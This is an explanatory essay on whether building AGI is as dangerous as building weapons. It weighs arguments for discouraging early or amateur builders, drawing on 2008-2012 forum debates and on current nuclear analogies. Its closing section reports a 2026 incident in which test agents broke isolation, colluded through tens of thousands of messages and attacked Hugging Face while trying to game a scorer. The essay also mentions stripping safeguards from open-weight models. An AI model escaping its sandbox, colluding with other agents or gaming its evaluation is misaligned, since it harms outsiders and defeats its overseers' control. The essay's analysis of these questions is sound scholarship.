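# Is building AGI as dangerous as building weapons, and should researchers discourage independent and early attempts?

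## What does it mean to compare building AGI with building a weapon?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Some researchers think that trying to build one endangers everyone, much as building a nuclear weapon would. They conclude that AI researchers should discourage one another from trying, especially alone or before anyone knows how to make such a system safe. Others reply that the comparison is wrong, that a lone programmer poses no such danger, or that discouragement does more harm than it prevents. People who hoped to build AGI were already arguing about this between 2008 and 2012. The dispute combines three separate questions: how dangerous it is to build AGI, who could build it, and what the research community should do about it.

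### The terms

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI in nearly the same way, as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. It adds that such a system would be highly autonomous and could do most paid remote work. For example, the same system could keep a company's books on Monday and take over from its translator on Tuesday without retraining.

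Definitions of AGI vary widely. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a system to match a well-educated adult, and scores it from 0% to 100% using the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) is stricter, requiring one system to combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable humans. OpenAI's definition, one of many collected in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), is stricter than the first in another way, because the system must outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The same paper repeats a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a threshold of $100 billion in profits. That threshold doesn't help in judging danger, because a sum of money does not show what a system can do.

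Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A system that outdid the best chemists, lawyers and generals at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can do nothing else. It matters whether a writer says "AGI" or "superintelligence", because some of the strongest warnings are about superintelligence and do not mention AGI.

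An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. This is a real possibility because of how developers train these systems. Aguirre explains that a modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical structure made of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Developers train the network by repeatedly adjusting the weights so that it does better on a numerical score. They choose the score but do not write the resulting behaviour, and they cannot work out that behaviour by inspecting the weights afterwards. So a company that trains a customer-service system to earn high ratings may end up with one that flatters customers and promises them refunds the company does not give.

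Misuse is people using a system to do deliberate harm, as when a blackmailer has a model write his letters. Misalignment can happen even when the builder has no bad intentions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, classify scams, fraud and blackmail as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, with a third category for effects on society at large, such as disruption of the labour market.

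Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to train a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP. To train it in one year, a developer would have to run about 32 such machines at once. Training compute is therefore a rough guide to who can afford to try building AGI.

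Open weights are a trained model's parameters, published so that anyone can run and modify them. A student can download such a model and retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests, without paying for the original training. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks, according to the Singapore document, which also describes the spread of released weights as irreversible.

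### The argument, premise by premise

An independent attempt is an effort by a person or small group outside the large laboratories to build a powerful system. An early attempt is an effort by anyone to build AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe.

1. AGI could cause a catastrophe that reaches far beyond its builder.
2. The danger comes from building or running the system, and not only from hostile use of it.
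3. Nobody can yet make such a system reliably safe.
4. An independent or early attempt has a real chance of success.
5. Discouraging such attempts lowers the total risk.
6. So a research community should discourage them.

The comparison with weapons supports only the first two premises. Nuclear weapons are the standard proof of premise 1, that a product of research can kill people who had no part in making it. They also make premise 2 easier to accept, because we already treat the making of some things as other people's business. If a neighbour were assembling a bomb in his garage, hardly anyone would wait to see whether he meant to use it before objecting. But the analogy is weak support, because it shows only that dangers of this kind exist, and whether AGI is one of them takes separate evidence. Some people who want urgent policy on AI reject even this much. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC,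 Stanford's centre for international security, describes the equation of AI with a nuclear attack as misleadingly simple.

Premise 3 concerns whether today's researchers can control what a trained network does, and the history of the bomb has no bearing on that.

Many people who accept the comparison reject Premise 4. If the neighbour in the garage has a textbook but no uranium, his plan is almost harmless, though just as wicked as before. Similarly, someone can believe that AGI would be as dangerous as a bomb and still think that a hobbyist with a few graphics cards will not produce it.

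The risk added by an attempt to build AGI is the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the chance that success causes catastrophe. Even if success were certain to cause catastrophe, an attempt with a one in a hundred chance of success would add a 1% risk, and an attempt with a one in a million chance would add a risk of one in a million. Two people who fully agree about the danger of AGI can therefore differ by a factor of 10,000 about the danger of a given project, because they disagree about its chance of success.

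Premise 5 can fail even when the first four hold, because a public warning's effect on total risk depends on who heeds it. Suppose ten groups are trying to build AGI, and a warning persuades the four most cautious to stop. That removes the risk those four would have added, but they were presumably adding the least. The other six may now work in secret, away from colleagues who would have spotted a mistake, so the total risk could rise.

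Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects premise 5 on different grounds. In a manifesto quoted by the technology newsletter Platformer, he argues that people and institutions with competing interests check one another, and that the best path is "delivering superintelligence to everyone". On that view, discouraging small builders makes matters worse because it leaves the technology with a few owners. Platformer objects that he has replaced the question of how to control the systems with the question of who holds them. The objection seems right for misalignment. Rivals can sometimes restrain a person who misuses a system, but if a single uncontrolled system is enough for a catastrophe, it is much less clear how having more builders would prevent one.

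The conclusion also doesn't follow directly from premise 5, which is only about risk. A community could accept all five premises and still decline to discourage anyone if it thought the lost research was worth more than the reduction in danger. People who make this argument usually assume that the danger is large enough to outweigh the lost research.

### Amateurs and early attempts

People who object to "someone building AGI in a basement" are often complaining about both who is building it and when.

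An attempt to build AGI can be early without being independent, as when a company with a hundred thousand chips trains one next year, while nobody knows how to make it safe. It can also be independent without being early, as when a hobbyist decades from now rebuilds a design that engineers have long understood. Both objections apply only to someone working alone now.

They also rest on different grounds. The complaint about amateurs is that small builders have no safety staff and no one supervising them, and that there may be thousands of them. Solving the safety problem would not resolve this complaint, because a safe method protects people only if builders use it. Users already strip safeguards from open-weight models easily, which suggests that some builders would not use it. The complaint about early attempts depends on premise 3 and would no longer apply if premise 3 became false. Until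 then, it applies most strongly to the large laboratories, because they are the most likely to succeed.

A researcher at a large laboratory who uses this argument to tell hobbyists to stop has to explain why premise 3 does not also count against the laboratory. There may be an explanation, such as a bigger safety team or outside inspection, but it is an additional premise and needs its own defence.

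### Three strengths of discouragement

"Discourage" is a vague word too, and it covers at least three responses.

The mildest form of discouragement is declining to help. For example, a programmer might refuse to review a friend's code, an investor might pass, or a scientist might leave a useful method out of a paper. The help refused is usually with capabilities research, which is work to make AI systems more able rather than safer. Social disapproval goes further. Colleagues tell the builder that the project is wrong, say so in public, and perhaps stop hiring or inviting people who do such work. The strongest form is legal prohibition, where a state forbids the attempt and punishes it.

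Aguirre argues for legal limits and makes the comparison with weapons himself, listing nuclear technologies and weapons of mass destruction among the things societies have already limited. He wants hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, and strict liability for anyone who develops a system combining high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. He thinks enforcement would be feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

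How sure someone has to be of the premises depends on the response they are considering. One person can decline to help on a hunch, because if the hunch is wrong, the builder can easily ask somebody else. For the same reason, declining achieves little by itself. A law requires more certainty because it binds even people who reject every premise. Its drafters also have to define what they are forbidding, which is hard when proposed definitions of "AGI" range from matching a well-educated adult to earning a set amount of profit. Premise 5 could hold for one response and fail for another, since a ban might push builders into secrecy but a quiet refusal is unlikely to.

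### The claim today

The best-known recent version is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), which argues that if any company or group builds a superintelligence, every person on Earth will die. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to control very capable AI, and Nate Soares is its president. They reason mainly that sufficiently capable AI systems will develop goals of their own that conflict with human ones, and that a superintelligence would easily win a conflict with humans.

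The thesis has conditions that the title omits. It applies only to systems built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and roughly the present understanding of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares call the default outcome lethal, but they also call the situation "not hopeless" because nobody has built a superintelligence and people can still prevent it. They propose a treaty.

The thesis is a very strong form of the first three premises of the numbered argument, but it is about superintelligence rather than AGI. Applying it to AGI requires a further step, from a system that matches people to one that far exceeds them. Aguirre provides such a step, arguing that once AI systems are as competent as human researchers at AI research, they will speed up their own improvement, probably to the point of a runaway. Premise 4 is not part of the thesis, because "if anyone builds it" leaves open who is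 able to build it. Since the warning covers any group on the planet, it is an objection to early attempts, and it applies to amateurs only because it applies to everyone.

A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the thesis remains unproven because it depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The first question concerns premise 3, and the second concerns premise 1, or at least the extreme version in which everyone dies. A reader who accepts only one of these premises still has a reason for caution, since a system that failed to defeat humanity might do enormous damage in trying.

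The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a much shorter text with far more names under it, appeared five weeks after the book. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until the public firmly supports it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025 that a group of scientists and public figures wanted this prohibition. The institute counts 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from the same petition run by another organisation, Ekō. Hardin (2026), in the institute's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell alongside a retired chairman of the US Joint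 Chiefs of Staff and the political broadcaster Steve Bannon.

This is legal prohibition, the strongest of the three responses, but it is conditional. Russell calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures first. It also concerns only when superintelligence may be built. The signatories do not distinguish between a giant company and a hobbyist, and the wording does not cover AGI that falls short of superintelligence. Their second condition goes beyond the numbered argument, because it would keep the prohibition in force if the public did not want a system, even one that scientists agreed was safe. On that point the institute cites its own poll, in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable.

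Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, denies nearly all of this. In an interview for Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called talk of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and described AI as "just another set of tools". He was speaking of AI in general and did not discuss the weapons comparison, but if he is right, premise 1 is false and the comparison has nothing to support. He added that the warnings do harm because some high-school students believe them and become depressed. Premise 5 leaves out this harm from discouragement.

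LeCun tells people to ignore the chief executives of AI companies, who have an interest in making their products sound powerful. The advice is sensible, but it also applies to some degree to LeCun himself, who is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company working on systems meant to overcome the weak reasoning he sees in today's models. He is calm mainly because researchers have often been too optimistic about machines overtaking people, and because he thinks present methods will not reach human level "for quite a while". Someone could fully accept this forecast about timing and still believe that the first three premises will be true when human-level systems arrive.

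## How did early AGI researchers argue about discouraging builders?

Between 2008 and 2012 most of the people trying to build AGI worked alone or in tiny groups. They and their critics argued in public, mainly on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the blog that preceded it. They disagreed about whether a project could succeed and whether success would cause a catastrophe, and they often did not make clear which question they were disputing.

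### Yudkowsky tells builders to wait

Yudkowsky once wanted to build AGI himself. In the late 1990s he proposed an AGI that would bring about the Singularity, futurists' name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence transforms the world. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives few details of the design and doubts that it was fully coherent, but he explains that he had assumed the Singularity would be too intelligent to go wrong. He had still not stopped in 2001, even after noticing that developers might need to make an AI friendly to humans.

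He changed his mind in late 2002. By then he understood more about optimization, the search for whatever best achieves a goal, and concluded that his old proposals would have killed everyone if they had worked at all. Very few of the possible designs are good for people, so a builder who doesn't know how to find one will almost certainly fail. Other builders told him he couldn't be sure they would fail. He thought this was like asking how anyone can be sure a lottery ticket will lose.

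Yudkowsky would not say that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have exaggerated his own importance. But he also refused to excuse himself for having no code ready to run, since he had fully intended to write it. He compares himself to a man who plans to load a gun and shoot himself in the head. Unlike the neighbour building a bomb, this man is the victim and wishes nobody else harm. One reader suggested a closer parallel with accidents during the development of the atomic bomb, when a researcher could start a nuclear reaction by putting one brick too many on a pile. Both comparisons support premise 2, that building the system is itself dangerous.

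He wanted other builders to adopt the rule he wished he had followed: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He thought being more careful than one's rivals was not enough, because even the best project in the field could kill everyone. He suspected that AGI researchers vividly imagined losing to a rival or running out of money, but did not fear their own mistakes in the same way. He also admitted that a researcher who followed the rule and said "I'm not ready" lost standing at once, because colleagues and funders wanted to see code.

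A reader asked Yudkowsky whether he was demanding 100% certainty. He said he wasn't, but that he wanted a precise definition of what it means for the AI to be friendly and a mathematical proof that the system has that property when it starts, assuming the computer chips work properly.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected that a group following this rule would probably have no influence on the outcome. He expected solving the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, and thought anyone working on safety without a concrete design would miss important things. He wanted to make whichever powerful AGI came first as safe as possible. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that a builder gains nothing by finishing first unless he knows his plan will lead to a good outcome.

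Legg and Nesov's underlying disagreement was about how much partial precautions help. Suppose a careless rival's machine has a 99% chance of killing everyone, and a more careful group could finish first with a machine that has an 80% chance. On Legg's view, the careful group should race. Nesov thought a near miss in designing the machine was still a complete failure, so the careful group's machine would be nearly as dangerous as the rival's. But he accepted that a plan with a 1% chance of working was worth trying if doom was otherwise almost certain. Another commenter agreed that the argument for racing could be valid but warned that people apply it in a biased way. That seems right, because any group that wants to go ahead has a motive to believe its rivals are reckless and close to succeeding.

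### Advice for a friend

In *Advice for AI makers*, a LessWrong thread from January 2010, the poster sought advice for a friend who was about to throw himself into AI programming and wanted to know how to make his system safer. The poster doubted the friend would achieve much, but hoped to assemble a "warning pack" for him and other builders. The poster called "don't do it" vital advice that the friend would probably ignore, and asked how to make the project "less genocidally risky". The friend had told the poster that he wouldn't make much difference to the field and so wouldn't create much risk.

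Some people took the request literally and suggested testing the AI in an isolated virtual world, or on a machine with no robotic arms or radio transmitter. One recommended choosing simple properties the program should have and proving them with a theorem prover, which is software for checking mathematical proofs. Another proposed wiring the computer to a device that could kill the programmer, and giving the program a strong incentive to set it off. The reasoning was that if the friend was terrified before every test run, everyone else would probably be all right. This was presumably a joke, but a builder who feels no personal danger does have little reason to be careful.

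Others urged the friend to give up, at least on AGI. One commenter said friendly AI would occupy several geniuses for a decade or two. AGI was hard too, the commenter added, which was why "the hordes of would-be meddling dabblers" had not already killed everyone. Nesov advised the friend to learn statistics and machine learning first if he wanted to make a useful tool. If he wanted to make a self-improving AI, Nesov said, he should study mathematics and computer science instead of starting to build. Someone else doubted this distinction would hold, because an AI meant for an ordinary job might discover that it could do the job better by building an improved AI.

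None of these replies relies on a comparison with weapons. One commenter, who put the chance of AGI at practically zero, recommended ordinary software testing and hoped for the friend's failure only if he was trying to make something like the smartest possible killer drone. That worry about misuse would apply even if nobody ever built AGI.

Commenters in the thread also argued about Ben Goertzel, who ran an AGI company called Novamente and was director of research at the Singularity Institute, the earlier name of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One commenter asked how anyone could persuade a stranger to give up on AGI when the institute's own research director was helping a colleague build one in China on a government grant. Yudkowsky answered that he and Goertzel each considered the other "mostly harmless". When someone asked how much of this harmlessness came from sensible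 thinking about risk and how much from inability to succeed, Yudkowsky replied that all of it came from inability.

This answer makes it harder to justify discouraging builders. Yudkowsky was excusing Goertzel for the same reason the friend had excused himself. If expected failure excuses a professional with a company and a doctorate, it also excuses nearly every amateur, leaving only people with a serious chance of success to discourage.

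### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel gave his side in an October 2010 essay, reprinted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), about what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". He was working on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that the Singularity Institute had helped fund in 2008. When he blogged about his work, many critics commented that they hoped it would fail. One told him that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety amounted to "committing the Holocaust".

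Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, which is premise 1 of the numbered argument. His objection was to "highly likely". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for it, so he put one together himself from four claims:

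1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI that started with roughly human values would probably soon lose its respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely. In a hard takeoff the system repeatedly improves itself and becomes enormously more intelligent, and people have little hope of stopping it.
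4. Unless it starts from a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the argument made sense if one accepted the claims. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, although he wondered whether great intelligence might bring empathy. He doubted that human values are fragile, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. This is a weak reply because those changes happened among humans, who share many instincts. They are poor evidence about a machine that starts with only an approximation of human values.

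He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible but said he couldn't estimate the odds. He expected it to come only after a system had obviously matched a very intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong sense of how likely different outcomes would be after a hard takeoff, and he thought that experiments with early systems would help people find out.

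These doubts are enough to undermine "highly likely", because the chances of successive steps multiply. If a hard takeoff has a 70% chance of happening, and a 70% chance of ending in extinction if it does, the chance of extinction by this route is 49%. But that would still be an appalling risk, and Goertzel's doubts do not show that his project was safe.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could supply the proof of safety that his critics wanted. A proof about a program applies to a real computer only under assumptions about physics, and physicists revise their theories. "Safety" and "friendliness" are also vague, and nobody knows how to turn them into a precise mathematical goal. He thought that one of his own designs, GOLEM, might lead to a provably safe system, but it would need far too much computation to be practical. The objection about physics has little force against Yudkowsky, who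 had asked only for a proof that assumes the chips work. The objection about vagueness is stronger, because if nobody can define safety precisely, waiting for a proof of safety means never building AGI.

In his answer to the Holocaust comment, which IEET reprinted, Goertzel said that people who held back beneficial AGI over speculative worries were "killing my grandma", because he expected AGI to cure diseases and extend lives. He also thought humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, whatever he did. He was more worried about malicious people using early AGI systems for destruction than about a hard takeoff.

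Goertzel listed the economist Robin Hanson, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among well-informed people who rejected the Scary Idea. A LessWrong reader asked whether he was right about Bostrom. Five years later, in *Superintelligence*, a review article named after Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) described Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI development, perhaps allowing only a small set of government-approved researchers to do it. Someone can support such rules without thinking that extinction is highly likely, but Bostrom hardly agreed with Goertzel about whether independent builders should go ahead.

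### The dialogue of 2012

Goertzel took up the dispute again with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, in written exchanges from January to March 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), they start from a good deal of agreement. Both expect AGI this century, regard it as a potential existential risk, and think a good outcome will take careful effort.

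Muehlhauser and Goertzel disagreed about whether a very intelligent machine could have a terrible goal. Their example was a machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser argued that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. He said the machine would be unlikely to change its goal, since doing so would lead to fewer Mickey Mouses. Goertzel called the goal stupid and suspected that a real system, interacting with the world, would drift away from it. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this, but said Muehlhauser's institute had none for its own view either, even though it paid people to work on such questions.

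Muehlhauser seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, because a machine has no reason to drop a goal just because people think it's stupid. But his argument shows only that a machine could keep a terrible goal, not how likely builders are to give it one.

Goertzel made this point with a story about Anna Salamon, who had written a paper with Muehlhauser. In 2010 she gave a guest lecture in Goertzel's course at Rutgers. By his account, she told the students that a superhuman AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its makers based it on an explicit theory of friendliness, and she defended this with the claim about random minds. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He planned to give his AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, and then to raise it carefully. Salamon then said that the risk was at least not zero, and that it was better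 to be safe than sorry. Goertzel complained, with some justification, that this claim was far weaker than her first.

Goertzel asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser conceded that the view was common at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it to his satisfaction. He promised to try to formalise the case and then write up arguments for whatever he came to believe. Goertzel said that he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably be destructive, but that other people's intuitions gave him no urge to stop.

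A commenter on the dialogue then made an argument without mentioning random minds. In this argument, a hard takeoff makes the AI overwhelmingly powerful, and its goals become fixed during the takeoff. This happens because an AI with vague or shifting goals will see that a successor with precise, permanent goals would serve its present goals better, so it will build one. The result is horrible unless the fixed goals include everything that matters to people, and the AI has little or no chance of arriving at human values by itself.

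This is a better argument than the one Goertzel attributes to Salamon, because it applies even to an AGI with friendly-looking goals. The careful upbringing Goertzel proposed for an AGI would have to teach it every important value before its goals became fixed. But the commenter accepted that the claims about values were hard to support with technical arguments. The case also depends on a hard takeoff, and Goertzel had said he couldn't estimate the odds of one.

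Another reader was puzzled that Goertzel could call it almost obvious that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might destroy everything people value, yet not understand why his project alarmed anyone. The reader had a point, because Goertzel argued as if his critics had to show either that AGI was almost certain to kill everyone or merely that the risk was not zero. This left out the risks in between, such as a 10% chance of extinction, which most people would want to know about before he went ahead.

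### FinalState

In 2012 a LessWrong user called FinalState claimed to have a working AGI, although the system was apparently unfinished. He seemed to be working alone. Other users responded by estimating his chance of success.

One user put the chance that he already had a working AGI at 0%, since his was unfinished, and the chance that he would finish it within a year at 2%. He got the 2% from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* attempts have all failed. He assumed about fifty earlier failures in similar or better circumstances, which gives 1/52, or 1.9%.

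Others thought this was much too high. One pointed out that academics, doctoral students, hobbyists, undergraduates and companies had already made hundreds of attempts at something like AGI, and all had failed. The user who had given 2% then realised that this was a homebrew project with no institution behind it, and lowered the estimate by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to between 0.02% and 0.002%. Another user objected to the formula because it starts by assuming that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, which is an odd assumption to make about strangers who claim to have built AGI. It allows only a one in a thousand chance that the true rate is below one in a thousand.

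Yudkowsky thought that 2% was too high by perhaps five orders of magnitude, which would make the right figure about two in ten million. He said he would have given a probability like 2% to EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, destroying the world when Lenat was the first person ever to try to build anything self-improving. Another user accepted one in ten million for somebody who was interested in AGI and put real effort into it, but set an upper limit of one in ten billion over the next decade for a random person from the Internet.

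Nobody calculated these very low figures. Laplace's rule would produce Yudkowsky's number only after about five million failures. One user also objected to counting failures at all, because if a successful AGI would have killed everyone, survivors will always see an unbroken run of failures. Another replied that anyone who knows enough about a subject to worry about this bias has better evidence than a simple count. With AGI, one can examine how the failed programs worked and how far they got. The estimates also reflect what one person could do in 2012, not what small builders can do now.

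Yudkowsky gave FinalState almost no chance of creating AGI, but he thought people like FinalState were significant because they believed they were about to create it, yet did not stop or take any serious precautions. He took this as evidence about human nature.

Yudkowsky's argument uses FinalState's behaviour to predict what other people will do. If someone who expects to finish an AGI soon doesn't take precautions, then a well-funded group that really could finish one may not take them either. This holds even if FinalState has no chance of succeeding, whereas the argument that "amateurs will destroy the world" requires an amateur to succeed. At one in ten million each, a thousand projects like his would together have about a one in ten thousand chance of producing AGI. Yudkowsky's argument gives little reason to discourage hobbyists, since persuading FinalState to stop would not have made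 any competent group more careful.

A user replied that people who announce a nearly finished homemade AGI are not a representative sample of humanity. The user argued that anyone who does this is probably something of a crank who badly overestimates his own ability, and that his carelessness may have the same cause. Yudkowsky gave this argument little weight. He said people had always used it to claim that future AGI scientists would be saner than the present ones. He added that some AGI researchers with millions of dollars seemed perfectly competent in other respects, and that their investors did not back off even when the researchers said they expected to produce human-level AGI.

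The objection holds against any inference from FinalState alone, because one crank's behaviour is poor evidence about a competent research group. Yudkowsky's answer relies instead on funded researchers and their investors, who are much better evidence, so FinalState adds almost nothing to his case. Another user similarly doubted that a random builder's carelessness was much evidence about people with a far better chance of success, but agreed that there were stronger reasons to expect people to neglect precautions.

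## Where does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold, and where does it fail?

The amateurs and critics of 2008 to 2012 rarely compared AGI to a bomb. The heads of the largest AI companies now make the comparison, usually for reasons that have little to do with discouraging people from building AGI.

### Who makes the comparison, and why

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Klyman and Piliero (2024) give other examples in *AI and the A-bomb*. Elon Musk has called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an AI version of the commission that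 regulates American nuclear plants. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also pointed to the IAEA as a model when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist behind the atomic bomb (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used the comparison to argue for export controls. In an interview for Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), he said of the US government letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic. Amodei was therefore arguing against the commercial interest of one of his backers, though Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors have fewer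 chips.

The US Department of Energy draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes the department's announcement that AI is "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States will win.

None of these people is asking his own side to stop building. If making AGI endangers everyone, it helps for one's own country to make it first only if that country would make it more safely. That is Shane Legg's old argument for racing, and comparing AGI to nuclear weapons isn't enough to defend it.

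The comparison can also be used against AI companies. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The technology analyst Ben Thompson replied that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. He wrote that Anthropic could either accept a subservient position or see the government destroy the company or remove Amodei (quoted in Gruber, 2026). An executive who compares chips to warheads to argue for export controls will find Thompson's argument hard to answer.

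### The case that AGI is worse than a bomb

A list usually attributed to Yudkowsky gives reasons why AGI is far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Some concern the technology. Nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity, they don't copy or improve themselves, and making one doesn't let anyone immediately deploy 100,000 more. Others concern knowledge. Scientists understand how a bomb works and can calculate the size of the explosion beforehand. The rest concern people's attitudes. Politicians take nuclear weapons seriously, eminent physicists don't mock the idea that an arsenal could be dangerous, and no venture-backed start-ups are trying to build bigger warheads.

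The reasons about attitudes are the weakest, because attitudes change. Heads of AI companies now make the comparison with nuclear weapons themselves, and some of the most prominent AI researchers have signed warnings. The reasons about intelligence and self-improvement are frightening, but, like the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they are about superintelligence, and they apply to AGI only if it quickly leads to something more capable. The reasons about copying and poor understanding are stronger, because they already apply to the systems that companies sell.

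### How much harm?

The comparison may understate the scale of the danger from AGI or greatly overstate it. The list includes the claim that a realistic full exchange between two nuclear powers would leave some people alive. If a misaligned superintelligence would leave nobody alive, it is a greater danger than nuclear weapons. But the effects of nuclear weapons are documented, whereas AI, as Klyman and Piliero note, has not yet caused mass deaths.

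The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The real odds were always either 0% or 100%, and further measurements removed the doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear war is different, because its probability reflects how unpredictable the future is, and more observation will not do much to settle it.

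This distinction is useful, but it is a weaker defence of building than it seems. AI companies keep building while researchers try to find out whether the risk is real, whereas nobody was pushing the asteroid towards the Earth while astronomers measured its path. If research can settle the question, builders have a reason to wait for the answer.

CISAC proposes nuclear winter as a better parallel for AI than nuclear war. Its essay describes AI as a disruption that spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways, and cites disinformation and political polarisation as early examples. CISAC also warns that equating AI with sudden annihilation encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. The harms it describes may be serious, but they come from millions of people using AI, so they are a weak reason to object to one person building it.

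### Does the harm come from making it or using it?

A finished bomb does nothing until somebody sets it off. Accidents during its development killed people in the laboratory but not in other cities. Those who want to discourage AGI builders fear a system that harms outsiders while its makers are still training or testing it, as happened on a small scale in July 2026.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal test of how well several of the company's models could hack. Each agent, a running copy of a model that can take actions by itself, had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and was using fewer safeguards than its customers get. The agents reached the internet anyway, compromising parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then the systems of Hugging Face,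 which hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Two staff members of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep separate, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part.

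The agents do not seem to have attacked Hugging Face out of hostility. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. OpenAI describes the main motive as cheating by looking for solutions online. METR thinks the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, more than to steal answers. The agents already had a way to produce the hidden text, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

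This is good evidence for premise 2 of the numbered argument, that the danger comes from building or running a system, not only from hostile use. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the model was not on sale. A law that covered only the release of models, or only their misuse by customers, would not have applied. Hugging Face was also an outsider that had not agreed to the experiment.

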